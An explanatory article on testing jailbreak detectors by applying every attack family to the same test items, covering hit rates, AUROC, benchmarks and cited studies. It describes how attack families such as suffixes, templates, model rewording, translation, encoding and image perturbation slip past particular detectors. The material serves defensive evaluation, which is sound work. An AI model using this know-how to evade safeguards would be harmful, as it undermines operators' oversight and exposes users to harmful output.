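# Testing jailbreak detectors on unseen attack families with the same test items

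## Jailbreak detectors and the parts of a detector test

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Developers train large language models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding ways around the training, such as role-play stories, translation into rare languages, and strings of apparent nonsense pasted after the question. As a further safeguard, operators can use a jailbreak detector, a program that examines the input, and in some designs also the model's reply or internal state, and flags likely attacks for the operator to block or check more closely.

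Operators want to know how a detector will do on kinds of attack that were absent from its training. They can run it on such attacks and count what it flags, but that count depends on the requests the attacker started from as well as on the detector and the attack. If a role-play attack is tested with one set of requests and a nonsense-string attack with another, a difference between the two counts may be due to the requests alone. A fixed-item comparison removes this problem by applying every attack to the same requests and running every detector on all the resulting prompts.

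### Attempted attacks and harmful answers

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test suite, defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true. LLM(P) is the model's reply, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is a function that decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. Under this definition, a prompt can't count as a jailbreak until the model has replied. Many detectors have to decide before then, from the input alone, so they detect attempted jailbreaks.

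A model may refuse a request that uses a jailbreak, or answer a harmful request that nobody disguised. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got forbidden answers from Llama 3 on 39% of their questions without any attack. Careful studies therefore record attempts and harmful answers separately. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) label a conversation piece by piece, because a model can still refuse a harmful objective. WildGuard, a classifier that *TRACE* (2026) describes, separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) records the detector's decision, its score and the jailbreak's success as separate entries, and matches them by attack method and by the number of the underlying request.

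The same split appears in published metrics, where it is easy to miss. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the "attack success rate" counts attempts that get past both the detector and the target model, while the "pass guardrail rate" counts those that get past the detector. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) has an equivalent pair of metrics for robots, which measure how often the detector fails to intervene and how often the harm then happens. The second rate is typically lower because an instruction that gets past the detector may still fail in execution.

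Judging whether an answer was harmful is itself difficult. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for simple string matching to 90.7% for a prompted Llama-3-70B. The judge that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released with *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reached 79.7% accuracy on the test set in *JailMeter* (2026), and nearly half of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were not. One reason for the difficulty, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators define success differently. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They interpret their own hit rates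 as measuring attack prompts detected, not harm prevented, and "hit rate" has the same meaning here.

The meaning of "jailbreak" also varies between papers. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so its detector should flag a harmful question even if it is undisguised. Meta's Prompt Guard, introduced in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is designed to detect techniques for overriding a model's safety conditioning, so leaving the same question unflagged may be correct.

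### What detectors read

The simplest detectors measure how improbable a text is. A language model assigns each token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. The filter of Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities,

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

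and flags the prompt if the average is too high. A windowed version checks ten tokens at a time, so that a long normal passage cannot dilute a short strange one. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest value found among the plain harmful requests of AdvBench, a public list. None of those requests set off the filter, and practically every prompt with a machine-optimised suffix did. The filter also stopped between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models. Since it responds to odd text and not to harm, fluent attacks tend to get through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for instructions hidden in emails, with excellent detection of unreadable attacks and poor detection of readable ones.

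Trained guard models learn from labelled examples instead. Prompt Guard is a small model (86 million parameters) that reads only the input. Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 prompts and responses. Some guards read both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that checks the reply as the model generates it, taking the prompt into account. Anthropic built it after attackers split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, which left little for an input-only classifier to detect.

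An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now runs on its public Gemini models. It also reports that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data, for instance when the prompts are much longer. Probes have usually performed worse than full language models used as classifiers, which is why developers often pair the two. But a probe built by Alfano and colleagues, which has about 350,000 parameters and produces a score at every token, caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that classified the text. Both were set to flag at most 5%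 of benign validation conversations.

Gradient-based detectors measure how the model would have to change to comply with a prompt. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of that reply. On certain parameters, harmful prompts produce gradients that point in similar directions. Xie and colleagues located those parameters using only two safe and two unsafe prompts. They score a new prompt by its average similarity to the stored unsafe pattern and flag it if the score is above 0.25. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) describes a related two-step method that checks the value of a "refusal loss" and then the size of its gradient.

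The last main type perturbs the input and compares the responses. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that changing a few words or slightly altering an image may stop an attack from working but hardly changes the answer to an ordinary question. It sends altered copies of the input (eight in the full setting) to the target model and flags the input if the replies diverge too much. Its accuracy was 86.14% on text and 82.90% on images. *SmoothLLM* (2023) similarly alters copies of the input, but it takes a majority vote on whether the replies are jailbroken and returns a reply that agrees with the vote. Such methods require several model calls per input. Detection also depends partly on whether the attack succeeds, because an attack that the target refuses in every version should produce little divergence and so may go unflagged. Zhang and colleagues evaluated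 JailGuard on attacks that had succeeded.

### One request through a test

Suppose an operator has instructed a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. "Who is the murderer in the novel?" can then stand in for a harmful request while being harmless. It is the test item, the underlying request before any attack touches it. (Items can also combine text with an image, and a test needs benign items too.)

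An attack generator is a specific method for turning a test item into an input meant to get past the model's refusals. One generator might append a 20-token string found by a search algorithm. Another might rewrite the question as a scene in which a retired inspector reminisces about the case. These generators belong to different attack families, which are groups of generators that alter an input in the same way. A generator's output is called an attacked input. In this example, the detector receives the two attacked inputs but never the original question. The researcher records which item and which generator each attacked input came from.

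The test also needs benign inputs to show what the detector does when nothing is wrong. For example, "Who wrote the novel?" keeps the same subject but contains nothing to refuse.

The detector now gives each input a score. Suppose the question with the suffix gets 0.91, the inspector's scene 0.41 and the question about the author 0.30. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, it catches the question with the suffix, misses the inspector's scene and correctly lets the question about the author pass. These scores don't show whether the model would have named the murderer in the inspector's scene.

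### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A real test has many such scores. Here are ten invented scores of each kind, sorted from high to low, including the three above.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.64, 0.52, 0.41, 0.18 |
| Benign | 0.79, 0.58, 0.45, 0.37, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 |

The hit rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.70, six of ten attacked inputs and one of ten benign inputs score higher, so the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raises the rates to 80% and 20%, while raising it to 0.80 lowers them to 50% and 0%. Because the same detector has different hit rates at different thresholds, a hit rate means little without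 the corresponding false-alarm rate.

People usually choose the false-alarm rate before setting the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues choose a target rate α, such as 1% or 5%, and set the threshold so that only that share of a benign calibration set scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Ten benign inputs are too few to set a threshold that strict, because one false alarm among ten is already 10%.

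AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be computed by counting the pairs in which the attacked input scores higher. For example, ten attacked and ten benign inputs make 100 pairs. If five attacked inputs score higher than all ten benign inputs, they contribute 50 pairs. If the other five score higher than 9, 9, 8, 7 and 3 benign inputs, they contribute another 36, and the AUROC is 86/100, or 0.86.

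A small change in AUROC can accompany a large drop in the hit rate at zero false alarms. Suppose the top benign score rises from 0.79 to 0.95. Only four pairs change order, and the AUROC falls to 0.82. But an operator who tolerates no false alarms on these inputs must now set the threshold at 0.95, and only one attacked input in ten scores above that, so the hit rate falls from 50% to 10%.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss most attacks at some thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored reference prompts, against a suffix attack named SAA on Llama-2. The AUROC was 0.942. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

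### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Running many attacks on one list of harmful requests became common in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, whose results were not comparable. One neglected setting, the number of tokens the target model generates before its answer is judged, could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that setting at 512 tokens, supplied a common list of 510 harmful behaviours, and included results for 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench followed within months, with four initial attacks and a shorter list of 100 behaviours, each paired with a benign one on the same topic.

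Both benchmarks exist mainly to compare attacks and models, and the main metric in both is attack success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's primary focus as a model's ability to refuse robustly under pressure.

That number cannot substitute for a detector's hit rate, as Chao and colleagues' results for a perplexity filter show. One of their attacks was a fixed, hand-written role-play template. Against Vicuna, an open model, it succeeded on 90% of behaviours both with and without the filter, so the filter had almost no effect. Against Llama-2, it succeeded on 0% both with and without the filter, so the 0% with the filter is not evidence that the filter detected the attack.

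Later benchmarks have mostly kept to this purpose. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on 160 forbidden questions across nine models, and added eight defences, again scored by attack success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how far attacks degrade the safety of a whole system. The materials from such benchmarks are still useful for testing detectors. For example, JailbreakBench stores each attack prompt with the index of its source behaviour, so a researcher can run a detector on the prompts and compare its scores request by request.

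## Applying every attack to the same test items

A fixed-item comparison fills in a grid. Each row is a test item i, and each column is an attack generator a. The cell where they meet holds the attacked input a(i). Every detector d has a threshold, t_d, and gives every cell a score, s_d(a(i)). Its hit rate on a generator is the share of that column above the threshold:

H_d(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[s_d(a(i)) > t_d]

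n is the number of items, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With 100 items, five generators and six detectors, a researcher produces 500 attacked inputs and collects 3,000 scores. To compare two attacks, the researcher compares two columns that contain the same requests.

### How different items distort a comparison

Suppose a detector catches 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones under any attack. A researcher tests family A on a set of requests that is 80% easy, and family B on another set that is 20% easy. The expected hit rates are:

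- Family A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82
- Family B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.58

The detector is equally good against both families, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from the items. Collecting more data of the same kind would not shrink the expected gap, even with a million requests in each set. The gap disappears when both families are applied to the same items. For example, if half of the shared items are easy, the detector scores 70% on both families.

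Testing the families on different items can also reverse a real difference. Suppose family B is easier to detect than A, and the detector catches 100% of B's easy items and 70% of its hard ones. On its own mostly hard set, B's detection rate is 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 70% = 76%, still below A's 82%. On shared items, half of them easy, the rates are 85% for B and 70% for A. The size of the gap depends on the mix of easy and hard items, but B's rate is higher on any shared list because it is 10 points higher on easy items and 20 points higher on hard ones.

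The researcher doesn't need to know which items are easy, because every item, easy or hard, counts toward both families' results. Using the same items also lets the researcher compare the attacks item by item. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 items under both families and misses 25 under both. Only the other 15 items provide evidence of a difference between the families. If the detector catches 13 of them only under A and 2 only under B, the families probably differ. A split of 8 to 7 could easily be chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these disagreements.

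### A 57-point drop with several possible causes

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench, jailbreaks gathered from the internet and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, more than any other model, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young says the drop is consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks and suggests the benchmark prompts may have been in the training data.

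The new prompts use different disguises from the public ones, typically presenting the request as corporate security work or academic research. They also make different requests. One public example asks for a script that takes over someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. If a detector flags the script request but misses the vendor's, the cause could be the different disguise or the much milder request. Some new prompts are barely harmful. The "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and nearly all the errors in that category were failures to flag.

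Dividing the drop between these causes would take four measurements, and the study has two of them.

| | Public prompts' style | New professional framing |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests | 91.0% | not tested |
| New requests | not tested | 33.8% |

Putting the professional framing around JailbreakBench's requests would show how the framing affects detection. Making the new requests without the framing would show how much harder they are by themselves. Without those two tests, the design cannot show how much of the 57.2-point drop is due to new attacks. Young acknowledges that the drop could reflect a shift in the kind of prompt, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in capability. Young also acknowledges that an author who writes attacks may favour styles they expect to succeed.

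The percentages are accuracies, so they also combine two kinds of success: flagging harmful prompts and passing benign ones. Going by the study's totals, the public pool has 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, while the new pool has 135 and 10. A detector that flags very little therefore scores much higher on the public pool. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for instance, passed 97.3% of all benign prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public pool to 24.8% on the new one. Working back from the published figures, its hit rate was 21–22% on the public harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the smaller share of benign prompts. By the same calculation, most of Qwen3Guard's drop came from catching fewer harmful prompts, with a hit rate of about 90% on the public ones and 29–36% on the new ones.

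All the guard models were tested on the same prompts, so comparisons between detectors within one pool are more reliable. On the new prompts, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Qwen3Guard, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where operators expect novel attacks. Across the whole test, however, Granite-Guardian wrongly flagged 34% of benign prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard, and a detector that flags so many prompts will catch more of almost any kind of attack.

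### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference in attack success rates supports the conclusion that one attack is stronger or one model safer. They give an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment, and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. Because the periods differ, these rates don't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

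Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which researchers often leave undefined. Defining it requires a criterion for success, a distribution 𝒟 from which the harmful requests are drawn, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. Comparing two rates is then meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate is a sound measurement of its probability (measurement validity).

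Their main example of incoherence is an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success on Llama 2 for its own attack and 31% for GCG, an algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes. The two figures estimate different things, because Huang's attack sampled 392 replies to each request, under 49 generation settings, and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

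Simply repeating a question was a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 the 160 forbidden questions published by Chu and colleagues, unaltered and 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model reached 88%, although the two studies used different judges.

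The requests themselves can undermine validity. Chu and colleagues' list includes a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's rules. This also helps explain why models answered so many of the questions without any attack.

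Errors by the judge are another threat. If the true success probability is α, and the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If two models have the same true probability, α = 0.5, a judge can still score them differently. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's replies, the judge gives a rate of 60%. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's replies, it gives 46%. The models appear to differ by 14 points, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say that standardising the experimental set-up is not enough.

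Most of this argument also applies to detectors. A hit rate estimates the probability that detector d flags a(i) when item i comes from 𝒟. If each attack is tested on different requests, each hit rate has its own 𝒟, as in the example of 82% and 58%. Applying every attack to the same items gives all the hit rates the same 𝒟, but the items may still be unsuitable. If some of them are harmless, a detector that correctly doesn't flag them gets a lower hit rate.

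The number of tries matters for detectors too. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacked inputs, and an attacker prepares ten versions of each request. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector flags all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of requests get through at least once. A table that reports the 95% figure for one attack and the 40% figure for another repeats the mistake in the comparison with GCG. The detector's threshold should also be the same for every attack, because a researcher who set a different one for each could produce almost any ranking.

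Judge error mostly doesn't affect the results, because the researcher can directly observe whether a detector flagged an input. It does matter if the researcher keeps only the attacks that succeeded, as Zhang and colleagues did when they evaluated JailGuard. A judge that makes mistakes then selects a different subset of the items for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nonsense suffixes may be especially likely to produce muddled replies that judges mistake for harmful ones.

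### Fixing the request, the input or nothing

Two detectors tested on the same request can receive different text, because an attacker may tailor the wording to each. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) show in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this changes what a test measures. They study stacks of defences, where an attack must get past every layer, and distinguish three set-ups.

| Held fixed | What each defence faces | Question the test answers |
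|---|---|---|
| The request | An input optimised against that defence | Which requests can an adaptive attacker get past each defence? |
| The exact input | The same input as every other defence | Do the defences miss the same inputs? |
| Nothing | An attacker who targets the whole system | What gets through in deployment? |

A fixed-item grid combines the first two rows. Detectors compared within a column receive exactly the same input, but attacks compared across columns share only the request, because each attack changes the input. If the researcher lets an attack adapt to each detector, the detectors in that column also share only the request.

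Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all three set-ups on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, with seven defences around two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2. In a statistical model of the Vicuna results, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Because every attack used the same requests, differences in their difficulty could not create a difference between attacks. A filter that blocks improbable text stopped all 100 requests when they carried a fixed suffix, but none when a search algorithm had wrapped them in fluent framing sentences. An activation probe on a middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89% of the plain requests, 22% of those with the suffix and none of the fluent versions.

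One result on Llama-2 shows why it also matters whether the input is fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a majority-vote aggregator in the style of SmoothLLM. When prompts were optimised separately for each case, attacks succeeded on 50% of requests with the aggregator and 15% with no defence. Most of this gap came from the prompts, because searching against the aggregator had produced stronger attacks. When both systems received the same prompts, those optimised against the aggregator succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it, an 11-point difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). For prompts optimised against the bare model, the rates were 17% and 15%.

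On Vicuna, separate optimisation had the opposite effect and hid most of the aggregator's benefit. On separately optimised prompts, attack success was 65% with the aggregator and 74% without it, a difference of 9 points. On the prompts optimised against the bare model, the rates were 54% and 76%, a difference of 22 points.

Neither kind of result predicts how a complete system will do. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests that got past each of six defences separately, and the counts suggested that 47% would get past all six together. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% did. The separate tests also suggested that the full stack of seven would refuse 60% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, but it refused 83%. Some of the layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they interact in ways that don't show up in separate tests.

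The study also shows a limit of using the same requests for every attack. Only 3% of attempts got past the strongest defence, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, when the attacker was the search algorithm, but 19% did when a language model rewrote the prompts. Out of 300 attempts with each attack on the same requests, 55 succeeded only for the language model and 6 only for the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the wording. The guard recognised the search's stock framing sentences as signs of a jailbreak, while the language model changed the request itself into something that looked harmless. Effort does not explain the difference, because the search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the language model tried 24.

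Against each of the other six defences, the language model did 46 to 68 points worse than the search. The thirtyfold difference in effort is an obvious explanation for these gaps. Giving every attack the same requests ensures that a gap doesn't come from the requests, but it doesn't equalise the effort behind each attack.

### Six detectors on 400 shared items

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same harmful items for five of its six attacks on models that accept images as well as text. The 400 items come from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection covering 13 kinds of risk. The five attacks are FC-Attack, JOOD, MML, VAJM and UMK. Some rearrange or disguise the request, and others add calculated noise to the image. The sixth attack, HADES, comes with its own items, so its results are not comparable with the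 rest. For every attack, the benign inputs are the same 400 from MM-Vet2, a test of general ability.

The researchers compared six detectors on the models LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use only the model's inputs and outputs. GradSafe uses gradients, and HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The sixth, Learning to Detect (LoD), is the researchers' own.

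LoD also reads activations. At each layer of the model, a simple linear classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of harmless and openly harmful inputs, and kept the layers where accuracy on separate validation data was at least 90%. The estimates from those layers form a short list of numbers. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and then tries to restore it, learns to reproduce the lists from harmless inputs. Its error is larger on unfamiliar lists, and LoD uses that error as its score. Since the training data contained no jailbreaks, all six attacks were new to LoD.

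These are the AUROCs on LLaVA, with an average over the five attacks that share items.

| Detector | FC-Attack | JOOD | MML | VAJM | UMK | Average of five | HADES (own items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.667 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.912 | 0.357 | 0.587 | 0.436 |
| CIDER | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.301 | 0.279 | 0.425 | 0.533 |
| JailGuard | 0.468 | 0.539 | 0.345 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.462 | 0.548 |
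| GradSafe | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.990 | 0.533 | 0.035 | 0.599 | 0.811 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.968 | 0.837 | 0.790 | 0.989 |
| LoD | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.999 |

GradSafe was the best detector on MML and the worst on UMK, while HiddenDetect did badly on MML and well on UMK. Both attacks were applied to the same 400 items, so the reversal must come from how the attacks change the items, not from differences in the original requests. A researcher who had tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the two detectors.

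GradSafe does far worse than chance on UMK, though Liang and colleagues call its result near-random. A UMK input scored lower than a benign one in more than 96% of pairs. The score therefore separates UMK from benign inputs well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would fix detection of UMK but ruin detection of MML, so an operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't use that separation.

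These strengths also depend on the model. On UMK, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.944 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.658 with CogVLM. GradSafe uses the model's own gradients, so moving it to another model in effect creates a different detector.

The published averages include HADES, which raises some detectors' averages more than others. Without it, HiddenDetect's average on LLaVA falls from 0.823 to 0.790 and GradSafe's from 0.635 to 0.599, while LoD's hardly changes (0.982 to 0.979). LoD still has the highest average on every model. On CogVLM, it averages 0.965 over the remaining five attacks, and HiddenDetect is second with 0.815. The gap is much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, where LoD averages 0.981 and GradSafe 0.952.

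Because the items stay the same, the grid can also show the effect of changing a detector's design. Liang and colleagues added openly harmful examples to the autoencoder's training data. On LLaVA, this raised the AUROC on MML from 0.965 to 0.991 and lowered it on JOOD from 0.967 to 0.946. The same trade-off appeared on the other two models, and on Qwen2.5-VL the loss on JOOD was larger than the gain on MML. Taking the harmful training prompts from HarmBench instead of AdvBench made little difference to the averages.

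### High AUROC, no detections

LoD's weak point is MML. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, it caught none of the MML inputs on any of the three models, even though its AUROCs on this attack were high (0.965, 0.925 and 0.880). GradSafe caught 47.7% of the MML inputs on LLaVA, 9.5% on Qwen2.5-VL and all of them on CogVLM.

LoD's hit rates on the other attacks also varied more than its AUROCs. At a 1% false alarm rate on LLaVA, it caught 79.7% of VAJM inputs but only 22.3% of UMK inputs, although both AUROCs were above 0.97. Its average hit rate over the five attacks that share items was 39% on LLaVA, 72% on Qwen2.5-VL and 66% on CogVLM. These averages were still the highest of the six detectors.

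*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the range of scores for each attack, which explains the zero. It is a separate write-up of the same method by the same group, not a second study, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. On LLaVA, every MML input scored between 0.443 and 0.536. Benign MM-Vet2 inputs averaged 0.107, but the highest reached 0.747. To keep false alarms at 1%, only four of the 400 benign inputs can score above the threshold. An AUROC of 0.965 implies that about 14 benign inputs outscored a typical MML input, so the threshold has to be above the whole narrow range of MML scores. At the more lenient threshold of 0.253, which Liang and colleagues suggest for practical use on LLaVA, LoD catches every MML input, but about 10% of held-out benign inputs also exceed it.

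Liang and colleagues examined one case in which a benign input outscored an MML attack. The input was a request for Python code to reproduce a figure, which was unusual compared with the simple questions about pictures that LoD had learned from. MML hides its request in mirrored text and a scrambled word list, which seems to make the model's activations look less unsafe.

The 0% hit rate also depends on the choice of benign inputs. The separate write-up includes a test with benign inputs from SEED-Bench, another general benchmark. On LLaVA, the highest score among these inputs was 0.238, and every MML input scored above that. The AUROC was therefore 1.000, and the hit rate at 1% false alarms was 100% instead of 0%, though both tests used the same kind of harmful items, attack and detector.

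### The same attacks on more items

Liang and colleagues also repeated the comparison for three of the detectors on a larger test set, with all 517 MM-Vet2 inputs and as many attacked inputs as they could get for each attack. LoD's averages changed by less than 0.001, which they take as evidence that its advantage does not depend on a small test set. Some results for the other two detectors changed a lot.

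| Detector, model and attack | 400-item test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA, MML | 0.327 | 0.579 |
| GradSafe, Qwen2.5-VL, FC-Attack | 0.959 | 0.604 |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL, FC-Attack | 0.603 | 0.435 |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL, UMK | 0.720 | 0.857 |

These changes are too large to be sampling noise. With 400 attacked and 400 benign inputs, the standard error of an AUROC is at most about 0.025, and HiddenDetect's result on MML changed by ten times that.

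The 117 extra benign inputs cannot account for all of it either. If the attacked inputs had kept the same spread of scores and every extra benign input had scored below all of them, HiddenDetect's AUROC on MML would have risen only to (400 × 0.327 + 117) / 517, or 0.479, but it rose to 0.579. If the extra benign inputs had instead all scored above the attacked ones, GradSafe's AUROC on FC-Attack would have fallen only to 0.742. So the attacked inputs in the larger test must have scored differently from the original ones, or something else about the runs must have changed. Liang and colleagues say they drew the original items at random and do not explain these shifts.

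The larger test also no longer applies every attack to exactly the same items. It has more than 2,300 attacked inputs for MML and somewhat over 1,600 each for JOOD, VAJM and UMK. The smaller test is therefore better for comparing one attack with another, although the shifts are a reason to treat the exact values for GradSafe and HiddenDetect with caution.

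## What each attack family changes in an input

A jailbreak succeeds only if the target model can still interpret the attacker's request. Almost every attacked input therefore contains some form of the request, along with whatever the attacker added or changed to disguise it. A detector can respond to the request, the disguise or both. Attack families differ in how much of each they leave in the input, so a detector can do well on one family and badly on another even when the underlying requests are the same.

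| What the attack does | What is left of the original wording | New trace | Detectors that could read the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a suffix | All of it | Extra text at the end, often improbable | Windowed perplexity filters |
| Wraps the request in a role-play or template | Usually all of it | Long framing text, often similar across attacks | Guard models trained on jailbreak prompts |
| Rewords the request with another model | The meaning, but few of the words | Invented context or justification | Guard models that judge meaning |
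| Translates it | The meaning, in another language | A language that is rare in ordinary traffic | Perplexity filters, multilingual guard models |
| Encodes it | Nothing readable until someone decodes it | Coded strings, decoding instructions | Injection detectors, classifiers that read the reply |
| Splits it into parts | Scattered fragments | Instructions for putting the parts together | Guard models that read the whole prompt or the reply |
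| Spreads it over several turns | Little in any one turn | A gradual change of subject | Guard models that read the whole conversation |
| Draws the text as a picture or flowchart | The words, but as pixels | An image full of text, a vague written prompt | Detectors that read text in images, activation probes |
| Mixes or transforms images | Varies | An unnatural image | Activation probes |
| Scrambles the request across text and image | The words, out of order or mirrored | A puzzle with instructions for solving it | Gradient-based detectors, guard models that read both |
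| Perturbs pixels | All of the text | Faint noise in the image | Detectors that compare the image with a cleaned copy |

The last column says what each detector could respond to in principle. Some test results contradict it.

### Attacks that keep the wording

A suffix attack leaves a question such as "Who is the murderer in the novel?" unchanged and adds text after it. GCG finds that text with a gradient search, and the result usually looks like nonsense. Chu and colleagues found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9%. AdvPrompter, which uses a fine-tuned language model to write readable suffixes, succeeded 34% of the time with or without the filter.

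A template attack puts the request inside a longer text, such as a story or a set of rules for an imaginary AI system. Many templates are based on a few that people shared online, so they resemble one another. Chu and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why Prompt Guard stopped nearly all of them. It cut the average success rate from 62% to 0% for AIM, a template copied from the internet, and from 70% to 0% for AutoDAN, which evolves new templates from old ones. These are attack success rates, not hit rates, but a fall to zero means the filter blocked practically every attempt that would otherwise have worked.

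Leaving the wording intact can also trigger the target model's safeguards. LAA, an attack in the same study, combines a template with a suffix and always includes the original question. It was the strongest attack overall, but it never succeeded on Llama-3.1 for questions about terrorism. Translating those questions into Zulu succeeded 40% of the time. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model may have extra safeguards against particular English phrases, which LAA keeps and translation removes.

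### Attacks that replace the wording

PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword the request, read the target's reply and try again. The murderer question might become a request for help with a book review that has to explain the final chapter. Each rewording can be different, so there is no fixed phrase for a detector to learn. Prompt Guard reduced PAIR's success rate only from 64% to 56% in Chu and colleagues' tests, and the perplexity filter did not reduce it.

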